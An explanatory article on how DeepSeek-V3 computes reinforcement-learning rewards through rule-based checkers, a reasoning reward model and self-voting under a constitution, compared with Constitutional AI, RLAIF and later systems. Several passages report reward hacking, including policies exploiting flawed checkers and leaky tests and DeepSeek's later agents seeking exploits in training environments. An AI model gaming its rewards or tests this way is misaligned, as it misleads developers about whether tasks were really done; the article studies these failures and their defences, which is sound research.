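# DeepSeek-V3's reward design: rule-based rewards, a reasoning reward model and self-judgment under a constitution

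## Rewards in reinforcement learning and the rewards DeepSeek-V3 computes by rule

DeepSeek-V3 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, with weights that anyone can download. It has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token (a word or piece of a word). DeepSeek reported benchmark scores close to those of the leading closed models of the time.

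DeepSeek-V3's training includes reinforcement learning, in which each answer the model writes receives a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. In the model's technical report, DeepSeek (2024) describes three sources of this reward: fixed rules that check an answer, a trained reward model that reasons in writing before it scores, and repeated votes by V3 itself. Rules are the simplest source, and DeepSeek uses them wherever it can.

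### From imitation to reward

A language model starts with pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text, 14.8 trillion tokens in V3's case. It can then continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects questions with good answers and trains the model to imitate them. Somebody or something has to write a good answer for every example. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, usually called the policy, writes its own answers, and the developer only needs a way to score them.

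In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, human raters read pairs of answers and pick the better one. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices, and then trains the policy to earn high scores from the reward model. Because the reward model copies human judgment imperfectly, the policy can drift towards answers that the reward model overrates. This is one form of reward hacking, in which a policy gains reward without doing what the designers wanted the reward to measure.

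People have a smaller role in V3's training, and it comes earlier. DeepSeek assembled 1.5 million fine-tuning examples. For mathematics, competition code and logic puzzles, it drew on an internal version of R1, its reasoning model, through specialist models that had their own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. For creative writing, role-play and simple questions, an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote the answers, and human annotators checked their accuracy before V3's own reinforcement learning began. DeepSeek mentions no human raters in its account of V3's reinforcement learning, and it does not say who or what produced the preference data for the reward model. All of post-training, including fine-tuning, took about 5,000 of the 2.788 million GPU hours used to train V3.

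### Group Relative Policy Optimization

A raw reward means little by itself. Eight out of ten is a fine score for an essay if the policy's other attempts got six, and a poor one if they got nine. Older methods deal with this by training a further network, the critic, typically as large as the policy, to estimate what reward to expect. V3 uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which does without the critic. For each question the policy writes a group of G answers, each answer gets a reward r, and the group itself supplies the standard of comparison:

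$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here μ is the mean of the group's rewards and σ is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread. A is the advantage of answer i: how far its reward lies above or below the mean, counted in standard deviations. Training then adjusts the policy to maximise, on average over the group,

$$\min\big(w_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(w_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{KL}$$

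where w is the probability that the updated policy gives to the answer, divided by the probability it had when the policy wrote it. Raising w pays when the advantage is positive, and lowering it pays when the advantage is negative. The clip puts a limit on this: once the probability of a good answer has grown by the factor 1 + ε, further growth earns nothing. The last term is a penalty, with strength β, for drifting away from a fixed reference copy of the model.

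For example, a model might give four answers to a maths question, with a correct answer earning 1 and a wrong one 0 (DeepSeek does not give its own values). If the first and last answers are correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training then raises the probability of the two correct answers and lowers that of the two wrong ones, with equal strength.

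If a judge scores four essays 7, 8, 8 and 9, the mean is 8, the standard deviation is about 0.71, and the advantages are about −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. If the same judge scores four other essays 7.9, 8.0, 8.0 and 8.1, the differences are ten times smaller, but so is the standard deviation, and the advantages are the same. If those differences of a tenth of a point are only noise in the judge's scores, the formula gives that noise as much weight in training as the full-point differences in the first set. DeepSeek later dropped the division. For its V3.2 model of December 2025 it only subtracts the mean, which would give the first set advantages of −1, 0, 0 and +1 and the second −0.1, 0, 0 and +0.1.

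When every answer in a group earns the same reward, every difference from the mean is zero, so the policy learns nothing about which answer to prefer. (V3's formula as printed would then divide zero by zero. The version in *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty answer-checking, adds a small constant to the denominator.) The policy therefore learns from better and worse attempts at questions of medium difficulty, not from questions it always or never gets right. This learning depends on correct rewards because, as Gupta and Joshi observe, GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts.

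### Matching an answer and running a program

DeepSeek gives two examples of questions with a checkable result. The first is some maths problems where the answer is a definite value. The prompt requires the policy to put the answer in a designated format, such as a box, so that a program can find it without having to understand the working. According to *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026), all such checkers then follow much the same steps: they extract the string, normalise it (strip spaces, unify notation), and compare it with the reference answer under some definition of equivalence. The policy receives the reward if the two match.

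The second example is programming problems from LeetCode, a site of coding exercises. A compiler builds the policy's program, the program runs on a set of test cases, and the results become the feedback. Comparing the program to a reference text wouldn't work, because many different programs can solve the same problem. DeepSeek does not say whether a program that passes only some of the tests earns partial credit, or how it weighs these rewards against those from the other sources.

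Neither check covers the reasoning, so a policy that reaches the right number through two errors that cancel gets the same reward as one that derives it properly. That reward is a mistake if the designer wanted to reward valid reasoning rather than just correct answers.

DeepSeek prefers rules for their reliability and calls the approach "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". An appealing style or a confident tone will not make a wrong answer pass a string comparison or failing code pass a test.

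### How far rules resist manipulation

A checker can reject a right answer (a false negative) or accept a wrong one (a false positive). A policy can exploit only false positives, so DeepSeek's reason for using rules amounts to the claim that they produce few false positives, or none that a policy can learn to trigger.

For mathematics, the evidence mostly supports DeepSeek's use of rule-based rewards. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (first circulated as *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*), Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 questions from each of four maths training sets and collected two model-written answers to each, 8,000 in all. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled whether each answer matched the reference, and on a sample of 1,000 its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators. The researchers then ran three popular rule-based checkers on the answers from their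 strongest model, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from R1. When a checker accepted an answer, the answer was right about 99% of the time or more. The checkers more often erred by rejecting right answers. The study's headline figure, that checkers recognised only 86% of right answers, describes the weakest of the three, a plain string matcher; the other two averaged 92% and 93%. On the hardest maths set the string matcher fell to 78%, and on general-science questions all three recognised between 35% and 58%.

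The rejected answers look innocent. One gave an angle as 45° where the reference had π/4. Another wrote out in full a formula that the reference gave in compact notation. Nobody could cheat with errors like these, but they do waste correct work. Huang and colleagues measured the cost by training a 7-billion-parameter model whose average on six maths benchmarks was 41.0 beforehand. With a rule-based reward alone it reached 55.0. When a small language model gave a second opinion on each answer the rules had rejected, it reached 57.3. Most of the improvement thus survived the false negatives. (A second opinion from a model carries risks of its own, and in the same study the policy learned to fool one such judge.)

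How a checker handles trivial formatting differences can matter more than how it handles mathematics. Xin rewrote thousands of reference answers without changing their meaning and ran them through four checkers, which accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures of one widely used configuration, which could accept an expression but reject the same expression followed by a full stop. The best performer was a string normaliser descended from DeepSeek's earlier maths work. This is mildly encouraging about V3, but DeepSeek does not name the checker it used, so nobody can infer V3's error rate from these figures.

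Xin also found a systematic false positive. One checker allowed a relative error of one part in ten thousand, so it accepted every answer that was off by one when the reference answer was 10,000 or more, and rejected every such answer when the reference was smaller. A fixed rule can make the same error consistently, even when its average performance looks good.

How much does a hole matter? Gupta and Joshi use a simple model. Let ρ⁺ be the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts and ρ⁻ the share of right answers that it rejects. If the errors strike at random, the average gap in reward between a right and a wrong answer shrinks from 1 to

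$$J = 1 - \rho^{+} - \rho^{-}$$

and learning slows roughly in proportion. In one study they review, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers on a standard maths test and accepted no wrong ones, so J is about 0.90. A language model doing the same job accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the right ones, which leaves J at about 0.50. At equal J, false positives also did more damage than false negatives. On this basis Gupta and Joshi call it sound to choose rules for their resistance to hacking.

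Much depends, however, on the assumption that the checker's errors are random. Suppose the policy fails a hard question four times out of four, and the checker marks one of the failures as correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, and the rewarded failure gets an advantage of +1.73, the highest that any answer in a group of four can get. If such errors are random, their effects average out over many questions. If a feature of the answer triggers them, and the policy can reproduce that feature, GRPO will reinforce it every time. Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled experiment in which researchers planted such a flaw in a rule-based checker, so that a certain word in the answer won the reward. The policy reached 85.6% accuracy on simple arithmetic tasks with a clean checker, but ended at 0.6% with the flawed one. Both checkers were deterministic rules, so using a rule doesn't protect training unless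 the rule is also free of flaws that the policy can learn to exploit.

Code is the harder case for DeepSeek's argument because tests can accept incorrect programs. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that a finite set of tests cannot establish that a program is correct on every input. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites an audit of two public benchmarks in which 25% to 28.5% of the tasks examined accepted at least one wrong solution. To see how such tests affect training, Zhang trained two copies of a small coding model with GRPO on the same 250 Python exercises. One copy's reward came from the original tests, about three per exercise, and the other's from a separate set of about a hundred. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, and nearly half of the wrongly rewarded programs had real bugs. Yet the two copies ended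 only 0.20 points apart on exercises outside the training set.

This result is reassuring but limited, because the models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 400 steps. According to Zhang, the tests rewarded mistakes the model already made, at a rate that did not grow over the run, and the model was not learning to exploit weak tests. A stronger policy with more freedom to act might learn to do so.

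DeepSeek (2026) has since reported, in its September report on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, that its staff frequently saw agents attempt reward hacking during reinforcement learning. V3's maths reward compares a boxed answer with a reference answer, and the policy controls only what it writes. V4.1-Flash, by contrast, trains as an agent that runs commands and edits files in a software environment, where the checks are often still automatic tests. The policy can then earn reward by exploiting a weakness in the environment, even if the rule that compares the result is flawless. DeepSeek does not give a rate for these attempts or say how many succeeded, so it is unclear how much they distorted training.

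DeepSeek responded by strengthening the safeguards around the rule. It isolates each environment and restricts network access, and a separate agent inspects each coding task for ways to cheat before the task enters training. DeepSeek also removed material from its benchmark tests that a model could use to recover the answers, but it still observed models looking for exploits in those tests.

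## Rewards from a model: written reasoning, repeated votes and a constitution

No rule can score a short story, and a program that compares strings may mark a correct answer wrong if it is written as a paragraph. For questions like these, V3's reward comes from a language model. DeepSeek describes using both a separate reward model trained for the purpose and V3 itself, which votes repeatedly on answers, guided by written principles.

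### A reward model that writes its reasons

DeepSeek trained the reward model from V3's fine-tuned checkpoints, so it started with V3's knowledge. When a question has a free-form reference answer, the reward model checks whether the policy's answer matches it. When there is no definite answer, as in creative writing, it judges the quality of the policy's answer using only the question and that answer.

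Judging answers is much harder without a reference answer. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from DeepSeek and Tsinghua University, tested a 27-billion-parameter judge on pairs of answers to questions with checkable solutions. The judge picked the better answer 59.8% of the time without the reference and 91.6% with it, where guessing would give 50%. On graduate-level science questions, the reference raised its accuracy from 55.6% to 99.8%. The reward for free-form factual answers may therefore be nearly as reliable as a rule, and most of the doubt concerns questions that have no reference.

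A conventional reward model writes nothing. As Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, explain, it gives each answer a single number r, and training fits these numbers to the raters' choices:

$$P(\text{answer 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}}$$

A preference pair records only which of two answers was preferred. If the preferred answers tend to be longer, a reward model that scores length will fit the data fairly well, and a policy can then earn reward by padding its answers. DeepSeek's preference data contain both the final reward and the chain of thought that leads to it. A model trained on such data presumably writes out its reasoning before it scores, which would make it a generative reward model, but DeepSeek gives no example of its output.

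Written reasoning might curb reward hacking because it can base the score on a check. If a prompt sets a limit of 100 characters and the reward model counts them, the policy gains nothing from a response that only looks concise. People can also read the reasoning to see what the model is rewarding. DeepSeek says the approach helps against reward hacking "in specific tasks", but it does not name the tasks or report a comparison with a reward model trained without the reasoning.

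### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

This argument only works if the verdict follows from the reasoning. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where it did not. A user asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. Human experts preferred the second of two responses, mainly because the first broke the limit and never named the product. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, chose the same response as the experts. But o3's reasoning included a length check and identified the missing name, while o3-mini's reasoning credited the second response for its emoji and for a heading that read "Under 100 Characters". A policy could get a favorable verdict from o3-mini by putting that heading above advertisements of any length.

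A judge choosing between two responses will often pick the right one through bad reasoning, because there are only two possible answers. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) contrasts this with mathematics, where it finds that models seldom reach a correct answer through invalid reasoning because so many wrong answers are possible.

Training can make this worse. Wang and colleagues measured how many of the human experts' reasons appeared among a judge's own. The best models they tested matched only about 40%. When they trained a judge with a reward for correct verdicts alone, its share fell from 25% to 21%, and the proportion of its reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. When the reward also depended on the reasons, the share of expert reasons matched rose to 37%. The measure gives no credit for a sound reason that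 the experts didn't mention, so the low shares prove little, but this limitation doesn't easily explain why the share fell under one reward and rose under the other. Using the judge trained on reasons as well as verdicts also produced a better policy, which scored 69.1% on a creative-writing test, against 62.0% for the policy trained with the other judge.

In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in judges that write a rubric, compare the two responses on each criterion and then choose a winner. Training on the final choice alone raised the accuracy of that choice from 72.8% to 74.9% but lowered the accuracy of the verdicts on single criteria from 58.6% to 54.3%. The judge was learning to pick a winner first and then adjust the individual verdicts to match.

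Their remedy, STEP-GRM, supervises the intermediate steps. During training, the judge learns from reference rubrics which criteria to examine. A second model with fixed weights assesses one criterion at a time without seeing the judge's final choice, and the judge earns reward for agreeing with it. The judge's accuracy rose to 65.8% on single criteria and 76.7% on the final choice. Chen and colleagues then used several reward models to improve the same 7-billion-parameter policy. With STEP-GRM's preferences, the policy averaged 48.8% on two tests of open-ended answers, a modest gain over the 47.1% it averaged with those of a conventional reward model that writes no evaluation. *RIGHTDIFF* (2026), by some of the same researchers, proposes another remedy, in which the judge must first list the differences between two responses and set aside those that should not count, such as length and formatting.

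How far these findings apply to V3 depends on how DeepSeek used its chains of thought, which it does not explain. If it trained the reward model to imitate good ones, it was supervising the reasoning itself, much as these later papers recommend. The reasoning may have drifted if DeepSeek rewarded only the final score. DeepSeek also does not say who or what wrote the chains of thought, or whether anyone checked them.

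### Votes from V3 itself

For open-ended questions, DeepSeek also uses V3 as a judge. It combines several of V3's judgments by voting and uses the result to train V3. DeepSeek calls this the constitutional AI approach, after a 2022 method from Anthropic in which a model judges answers by a written set of principles. DeepSeek says that adding "constitutional inputs" lets it steer V3 in the direction the constitution sets.

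The value of this feedback depends on how well V3 judges. DeepSeek measured this with RewardBench, which asks the judge to pick the better of two answers to a prompt. One answer has been verified as better, and guessing scores 50%. Lambert and colleagues built the benchmark from existing datasets and divided it into four categories. Chat has 358 mostly easy pairs, such as an answer from GPT-4 Turbo and one from a far weaker model. Chat-Hard has 456 pairs, including some in which the worse answer is polished but addresses a slightly different question. Safety tests whether the judge prefers refusals to dangerous answers, and helpful answers to refusals when a harmless question merely sounds dangerous. Reasoning pairs correct solutions in mathematics and code with faulty ones.

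| V3's accuracy (%) | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judgment | 96.9 | 79.8 | 87.0 | 84.3 | 87.0 |
| Majority of six | 96.9 | 82.6 | 89.5 | 89.2 | 89.6 |
| Change | 0.0 | +2.8 | +2.5 | +4.9 | +2.6 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best competing model in DeepSeek's comparison, averaged 88.7. V3 scored lower than that with one judgment and higher with six, but DeepSeek gives no six-vote score for Claude.

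Almost half of the gain from voting comes from the Reasoning category, where DeepSeek could often use rules instead. Voting did not change the Chat score. Chat-Hard is the closest of the four categories to the open-ended questions that V3 votes on in training, and even with voting, V3 chose the worse answer in more than one in six Chat-Hard pairs. None of the categories tests literary quality.

A simple calculation shows how much voting could achieve if V3's errors were random. Suppose five judges are each right 87% of the time, independently of one another. The chance that at least three of them are right is

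$$\sum_{j=3}^{5} \binom{5}{j}\, 0.87^{\,j}\, 0.13^{\,5-j} \approx 0.98$$

Six votes, with a coin toss to settle ties, give exactly the same figure. Independent errors would thus have cut V3's error rate from 13% to about 2%, but it fell only to 10.4%. Most of V3's errors recur from one vote to the next. This is unsurprising, since all the votes come from one model with the same gaps and tastes. If V3 judges a certain pair correctly 70% of the time, five votes raise that to 84%. If it judges the pair correctly only 30% of the time, five votes lower that to 16%. Voting makes V3's verdict more consistent, whether or not the verdict is right. (Some of the recurring errors may belong to the benchmark. When Liu and colleagues examined their own judge's mistakes on this and other tests, they disagreed with a few of the official labels.)

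Consistency still has some value in training because GRPO can magnify small random differences between scores. Averaging several judgments shrinks those differences, but it does not reduce a preference that all the votes share.

DeepSeek leaves out most of what another laboratory would need to reproduce the method. It does not publish the constitution or say how many principles it contains. The benchmark test used six votes, but training may have used a different number. DeepSeek does not explain whether V3 compares answers in pairs or scores them one at a time, or how the votes are converted into the reward that GRPO needs. It also does not say how voting works alongside the trained reward model, although both handle questions without a definite answer.

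*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model, describes using repeated votes to produce training data for a reward model. V3 compares each pair of answers four times, with their order shuffled at random. DeepSeek averages the four judgments, keeps only pairs with a clear winner, and uses the resulting 66,000 pairs to train a reward model that outputs a single number. The paper says that the work builds on V3's pipeline, so the votes in V3's own training may have served the same purpose, but this is a guess.

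### The evidence from open-ended tests

DeepSeek says that V3's feedback on itself significantly improved its performance in subjective evaluations, but it doesn't report a training run that leaves out the voting or the constitution for comparison. The nearest evidence is a comparison with V3's predecessor, DeepSeek-V2.5. V3 scored 85.5 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, up from 76.2 for V2.5, and 70.0 on AlpacaEval 2.0, which adjusts for the length of answers, up from 50.5.

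Too much else changed between the two models to attribute these gains to self-voting. V3 has nearly three times as many parameters, and it had new pre-training and fine-tuning data, including material from R1. Its score on a standard maths test also rose from 74.7 to 90.2, which self-voting is unlikely to have caused. The AlpacaEval result is harder to explain by general ability. V3 beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 18 points there, although the two were about level on Arena-Hard and on a broad test of knowledge. Something in V3's post-training evidently helped on AlpacaEval in particular, and self-voting is one possible cause.

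The judge in both tests was an older version of GPT-4, so a higher score may reflect a closer fit to that model's preferences. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, V3 compared answers using Arena-Hard's prompt format, which tells the judge to write its own answer first and then look for helpfulness, relevance and concision. If DeepSeek used the same prompt for V3's votes on itself, training would have rewarded V3 for the qualities the Arena-Hard judge is told to look for.

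### Principles and votes put to the test

In April 2025 Liu and colleagues published the experiments on principles and voting that V3's report lacks. They first tested whether principles help a judge. GPT-4o wrote principles for each question in Chat-Hard and used them to score the answers, four times per question. The researchers kept only the principles that led to the correct choice. They then compared judges using no principles, their own principles, and the filtered set.

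| Accuracy on Chat-Hard (%) | No principles | Own principles | Filtered principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.1 | 75.9 | 77.8 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 59.1 | 64.0 | 68.0 |

GPT-4o gained nothing from its own principles and 1.7 points from the filtered ones. Gemma, a smaller open model from Google, gained from both. On a second test, which measured whether answers follow precise instructions, neither model gained from its own principles, and both gained between one and two points from the filtered set. The filtering used the correct answers to the test questions, so the results show what well-chosen principles could do, but a developer without those answers could not select principles this way. For V3, the results suggest that the wording of the constitution matters and that a strong judge may gain little from principles it could have generated itself.

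Liu and colleagues concluded that a judge should learn to write good principles for each question. Their method, Self-Principled Critique Tuning, begins with questions whose best answer is already known. Three times per question, an existing model, DeepSeek-V2.5, writes principles, uses them to criticise each answer, and scores each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers discard every attempt that fails to give the best answer the top score, and they drop questions that the model gets right all three times because these are too easy. For some questions they also tell the model which answer is best and let it write a justification, though these justifications sometimes skip the reasoning needed to judge the answers. They then fine-tune the new judge on the remaining attempts.

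The next stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO. The judge writes four evaluations of each question, and an evaluation earns +1 if it gives the best answer the highest score and −1 otherwise. This reward is rule-based, even though the judge's own task has no rule. The reward does not depend on the quality of the critique, and Wang and colleagues later found that this kind of training makes a judge's reasons worse.

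The finished judge, DeepSeek-GRM, evaluates the same answers several times, with new principles and a new answer order each time, and the scores are added up. Liu and colleagues also trained a "meta reward model" to predict which evaluations are sound. It discards the worse half before the scores are added. The table gives the average over four sets of benchmark scores for the 27-billion-parameter version.

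| DeepSeek-GRM-27B | One evaluation | Eight | Thirty-two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding all scores | 67.9 | 70.6 | 71.0 |
| Adding the better half | – | 72.0 | 72.8 |

Thirty-two votes thus add 3.1 points to the starting score of 67.9, and the meta reward model adds another 1.8. But the starting score exaggerates the benefit of voting because it comes from evaluations with some randomness in the wording. When the judge always chose the most probable next token, one evaluation scored 69.9, only 1.1 points below the score with thirty-two votes. Writing principles helped more than that, since the 69.9 fell to 67.5 without them. Principles written by DeepSeek-GRM also helped a stronger judge, GPT-4o, which reached 78.1 on Chat-Hard. This was slightly better than with the filtered set, and this time nobody had used the test's answers to select the principles.

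A plain judge with the same training, which picked the best answer without scoring each one, gained only 0.6 points from eight votes. Liu and colleagues attribute DeepSeek-GRM's larger gain to the variety of its principles, since each new set leads the model to judge the answers from a different perspective. If V3 applies one fixed constitution in every vote, its votes may vary less in perspective, which would be consistent with the many errors they share.

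Liu and colleagues also gave V3 a shortened version of the training, fine-tuning it on 50,000 examples without reinforcement learning. It then scored 88.4 on RewardBench with one evaluation. Without this training, V3 scored 87.0, or 89.6 with six votes. All these figures measure how well the models judge answers. The researchers did not train a policy with DeepSeek-GRM, which they list as future work, so the figures don't show how much such training would improve V3's own answers.

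Most of the examined failures came from questions too complex or specialised for the judge, even when its principles were sensible. In one case, a user complained that an assistant had given wrong cryptocurrency prices. One answer admitted that it had no live data and explained where to look, while the other gave a new list of prices. DeepSeek-GRM listed price accuracy as its most important criterion and credited the second answer with accurate prices, though it could not check them. It still preferred the first answer, which the benchmark counted as an error.

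## Comparison with Constitutional AI, RLAIF and later systems

DeepSeek took the name of its self-voting method from Anthropic's Constitutional AI, but the two methods overlap only partly. Some other systems are closer to what DeepSeek describes, and their developers published measurements that the V3 report does not include.

### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out in *Constitutional AI* to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. They started from an assistant trained on human feedback for helpfulness alone, so it often complied with dangerous requests.

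In the first stage, this assistant corrects its own answers. For example, one prompt asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommends an app. The researchers then tell it to identify anything harmful or illegal in that answer, and it writes a critique saying that the hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be against the law. When told to rewrite the answer, it advises against the hacking. Each principle is a pair of instructions, one for the critique and one for the revision. The procedure makes four successive revisions, drawing one of 16 principles at random for each. The researchers applied this to 182,831 prompts, of which people wrote 42,496 and a model wrote the rest. They then fine-tuned a pre-trained model on the revisions, along with ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful.

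Large models did almost as well when told to revise their responses without critiquing them first. Many critiques were inaccurate or overstated, but Bai and colleagues kept the critique step because it might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

V3's voting resembles the second stage of Constitutional AI. In that stage, the fine-tuned model generates two answers to a harmful prompt. A separate feedback model, usually a plain pre-trained one, receives the conversation, the two answers and one principle from a second set of 16. One of these principles is to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The probabilities the feedback model assigns to the two answers become the label, so a label can record a mild preference as well as a strong one. The labels are used to train a preference model (Anthropic's term for a reward model), and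 reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to score well with it.

Letting the feedback model reason in writing before it chose made it more accurate but overconfident. The reasoning usually ended by naming an option, which pushed that option's probability close to 1. Bai and colleagues therefore limited these labels to between 40% and 60%. In the usual formula for reward models, a preference with probability p corresponds to a difference in scores of

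$$r_1 - r_2 = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A label of 99% thus corresponds to a gap of 4.6, and a label of 60% to a gap of 0.4. Without the limit, the trained assistant gave more extreme responses. The same limit would probably help V3 less, because GRPO would enlarge the small gaps again.

Crowdworkers who compared the finished assistant with others in conversation found it more harmless than assistants trained on human labels for harm, with little loss of helpfulness. It almost never dodged a question. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because Bai and colleagues told these crowdworkers to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one if both were equally harmless, whereas the rival assistant was trained on older labels from workers who rewarded evasion.

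In 2022, Anthropic trained its Constitutional AI preference model on 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness. DeepSeek uses V3's votes for open-ended questions in general, including much of what Anthropic left to people.

The paper also offers some informal support for DeepSeek's claim that a constitution can steer a model. When the assistant became too accusatory, the researchers rewrote the principles to discourage this, and its behaviour seemed to improve.

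Anthropic has since moved away from a simple list of principles, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (2026). The new constitution, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its Claude models, and lists several of those models among its authors. It is over 35,000 tokens long, according to Willison's blog post *Claude's new constitution* (2026). Anthropic explained in its own post of the same title (2026) that it uses the document at various stages of training. Claude uses it to write synthetic training data and to rank possible responses, and Anthropic can train later models on both.

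### RLAIF and direct scores

Constitutional AI changed both the answers a model learned from and the source of its preference labels, so its results do not isolate the value of AI labels. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) tested that value directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, which compares reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The Google researchers trained small versions of the company's PaLM 2 to summarise Reddit posts and to hold helpful or harmless conversations. For each task, they trained one reward model on human preferences and another on the preferences of a large PaLM 2 model. The large model judged each pair of answers in both orders, because an answer's position could influence its choice. Human evaluators then compared the trained policies with each other and with the fine-tuned model that training had started from.

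| How often evaluators preferred the first to the second | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback vs. starting model | 73% | 64% |
| AI feedback vs. starting model | 71% | 63% |
| AI feedback vs. human feedback | 50% | 52% |
| Direct AI scores vs. starting model | 74% | 66% |

AI labels worked about as well as human labels, at less than a tenth of the estimated cost. They worked better for harmless dialogue. Evaluators judged 88% of answers harmless when the model was trained with AI labels, compared with 76% when it was trained with human labels and 64% for the starting model.

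The last row of the table describes direct RLAIF, which has no separate reward model. During reinforcement learning, a language model rates each answer from 1 to 10. Lee and colleagues weight every possible rating i by the probability P(i) that the model gives it:

$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i)$$

If the judge assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to the ratings 6, 7 and 8, the score is the weighted average, 7.1. The researchers rescale this to lie between −1 and 1 and use it as the reward. A single judgment thus provides some of the detail that V3 would need several votes to get.

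Evaluators preferred summaries from direct RLAIF 60% of the time over those from a policy whose reward model had learned from the same judge. Lee and colleagues suggest that a reward model becomes less accurate as the policy's answers move away from those it was trained on. For helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting policy were the same model, so the model improved using its own judgments, and people confirmed the improvement. This is good evidence for the basic idea behind V3's votes, although the model was small and the judge stayed fixed while the policy changed.

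The judge did not have to match human preferences very closely. On summaries, the small PaLM 2 model agreed with them only 62.7% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the large one. A reward model trained on the small model's labels still produced a policy that evaluators preferred to the starting model 68% of the time. Random errors in the labels may largely have cancelled out.

Other results are less encouraging for V3's design. Averaging several reasoned judgments reduced the labeller's agreement with people, whereas Anthropic had found a small gain from averaging five and DeepSeek found a larger one from six votes. Detailed rating instructions, the study's closest equivalent to a constitution, raised agreement by 1.3 points on summaries and 0.7 on harmlessness but lowered it by 0.2 on helpfulness. Adding written reasoning to the short prompt helped more consistently, raising agreement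 by 1.2 to 1.4 points on all three tasks.

### Judges that learn

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, let the judge change along with the policy. They fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. In each round, the model writes four answers to each new prompt and scores each answer three times on a five-point scale, which adds points for qualities such as relevance, clarity and expertise. The researchers average the scores, and the best and worst answers form a preference pair. The model trains on thousands of these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one without a separate reward model. The updated model writes and judges the answers for the next round.

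The first model had a win rate of 9.9% against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0. Two rounds of self-training raised this to 15.4% and then 20.4%. The average answer more than doubled in length, and these win rates are not adjusted for length, unlike the one DeepSeek reports for V3. Blind human comparisons on 50 prompts also showed improvement, but the raters were the researchers.

The model also became a slightly better judge. Its agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% to 81.7%, although neither round trained it on judging. The initial judging examples, which the researchers had selected using human rankings, contributed more. Without them, agreement was only 65.1%. The wording of the judging prompt had the largest effect. When the researchers gave the model trained without those examples a differently worded five-point scale, agreement fell to 26.6%. The wording of V3's constitution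 may have a similarly large effect.

Mathematics and reasoning improved less than other tasks. Yuan and colleagues infer that the model mainly learned to make better use of its existing knowledge. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical paper, analyses an extreme form of self-rewarding in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it. This reward reinforces answers the model was already likely to give. Principles and rubrics add an external standard, though the model still has to interpret them.

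Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, gives the judge another outside reference. As with V3, rules determine the reward for mathematics and code, and the model judges its own open-ended answers. It first learns to judge from preference data during fine-tuning, then compares its answers in pairs during reinforcement learning and ranks them using rubrics. The core rubrics express the values Moonshot wants in an assistant, others are meant to prevent reward hacking, and Moonshot's data team writes more for particular kinds of instruction. The model can weigh most of these against its own judgment, but some are mandatory.

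Throughout this training, Moonshot also updates the judge using K2's latest answers to questions with checkable results, so the judge keeps learning from cases where a rule can show it was wrong. DeepSeek reports no such correction for V3's votes. Moonshot's approach assumes that getting better at judging checkable answers, such as algebra, also makes the judge better at subjective questions, such as the quality of a poem, which may not be true.

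### DeepSeek's later models

Rubrics also became central to DeepSeek's own training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a system that still uses rule-based rewards for reasoning and agent tasks, with additional terms for length and for keeping to one language. On general tasks, a generative reward model scores the answers using a separate rubric for each prompt. DeepSeek gives no examples, but a rubric for a letter to a landlord might require the letter to describe the fault, ask for a repair by a certain date and stay under a page. A judge can check these points more easily than it can decide whether the letter is helpful. However, it is hard to write a good rubric for every prompt, and DeepSeek does not say who or what writes them.

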